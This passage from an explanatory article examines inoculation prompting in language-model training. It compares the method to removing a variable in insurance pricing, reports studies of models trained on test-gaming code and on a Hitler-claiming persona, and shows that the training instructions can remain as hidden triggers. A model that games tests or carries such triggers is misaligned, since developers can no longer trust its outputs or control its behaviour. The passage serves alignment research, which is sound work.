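| Claude's ethical dilemmas | Encourages ethical reasoning | Neutral | Fell from 22% to about 3% |
| Inoculation on existing data | None added | Requests the behaviour | Usually falls |
| Recontextualisation | Discourages the behaviour | Permits it | Meant to fall |

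In each case, the model learns to behave under the training prompt as it did under the prompt used to write the answers. Training pushes the model towards better behaviour if the answers are better than one would expect from the training prompt, and towards worse behaviour if they are worse. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar effect with a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Placing this prompt before well-behaved responses during training reduced misbehaviour further.

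The researchers reported that training on the honest programs without the encouraging prompt produced nearly as much gaming as ordinary training on answers that all gamed the tests. A critic pointed out that the ordinary training had kept the encouraging prompt. This is inoculation, which should reduce gaming under other prompts, so the comparison may make the honest programs look more harmful than they are.

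### How far the comparison with a removed variable goes

Inoculation resembles the insurance method of including sex as an input during training and averaging over it afterwards. If the insurer leaves sex out, the model attributes part of the effect of sex to smoking. Similarly, a language model trained on bad behaviour without an inoculation prompt learns that behaviour as part of its general character. Both methods supply an explanation during training so that the rest of the model absorbs less of the effect, and developers remove the explanation before use.

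However, someone who uses an inoculated model leaves the instruction out instead of averaging over prompts. This is more like scoring every applicant as a man.

A more serious difference is that the insurer has data on both sexes, whereas in standard inoculation every training example contains the instruction, so the data do not show how the model should behave without it. The insurer had the same problem with men with degrees from a girls' college. The rule is again underspecified, and the model's behaviour without the instruction depends on what it had learned earlier and how it generalises. Inoculation also relies on the model already understanding the instruction and being willing to follow it. Riché and colleagues found that inoculation failed to suppress hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request, and failed to suppress a cipher that the model did not yet know.

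The instruction may work partly for a reason unrelated to its meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with any fixed prompt can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so wanted habits weaken along with unwanted ones when the prompt is absent. Rephrasing the instruction across examples reduced this effect.

Finally, an inoculated model can still receive the instruction used in training, or something like it, whereas an averaged predictor no longer has sex as an input. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had learned to claim to be Hitler when a question used a certain format, and did so 31% of the time. They inoculated new models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of ten models made the claim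 at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100%, and even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often triggered the claim. A different inoculation prompt left fewer such triggers.

Training a model on its own answers can also help. In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they restored the prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and about 22% if it had trained on another model's.

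In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues add some of the missing combinations to the data. For examples that show only the wanted trait, they replace the inoculation prompt with a variety of ordinary prompts. Across six tasks, making such examples 5% of the data preserved more of the wanted trait on average and made the unwanted one harder to trigger. Using a single ordinary prompt instead of varied ones reduced the benefit, and on one task it made the unwanted trait easier to trigger than under standard inoculation.
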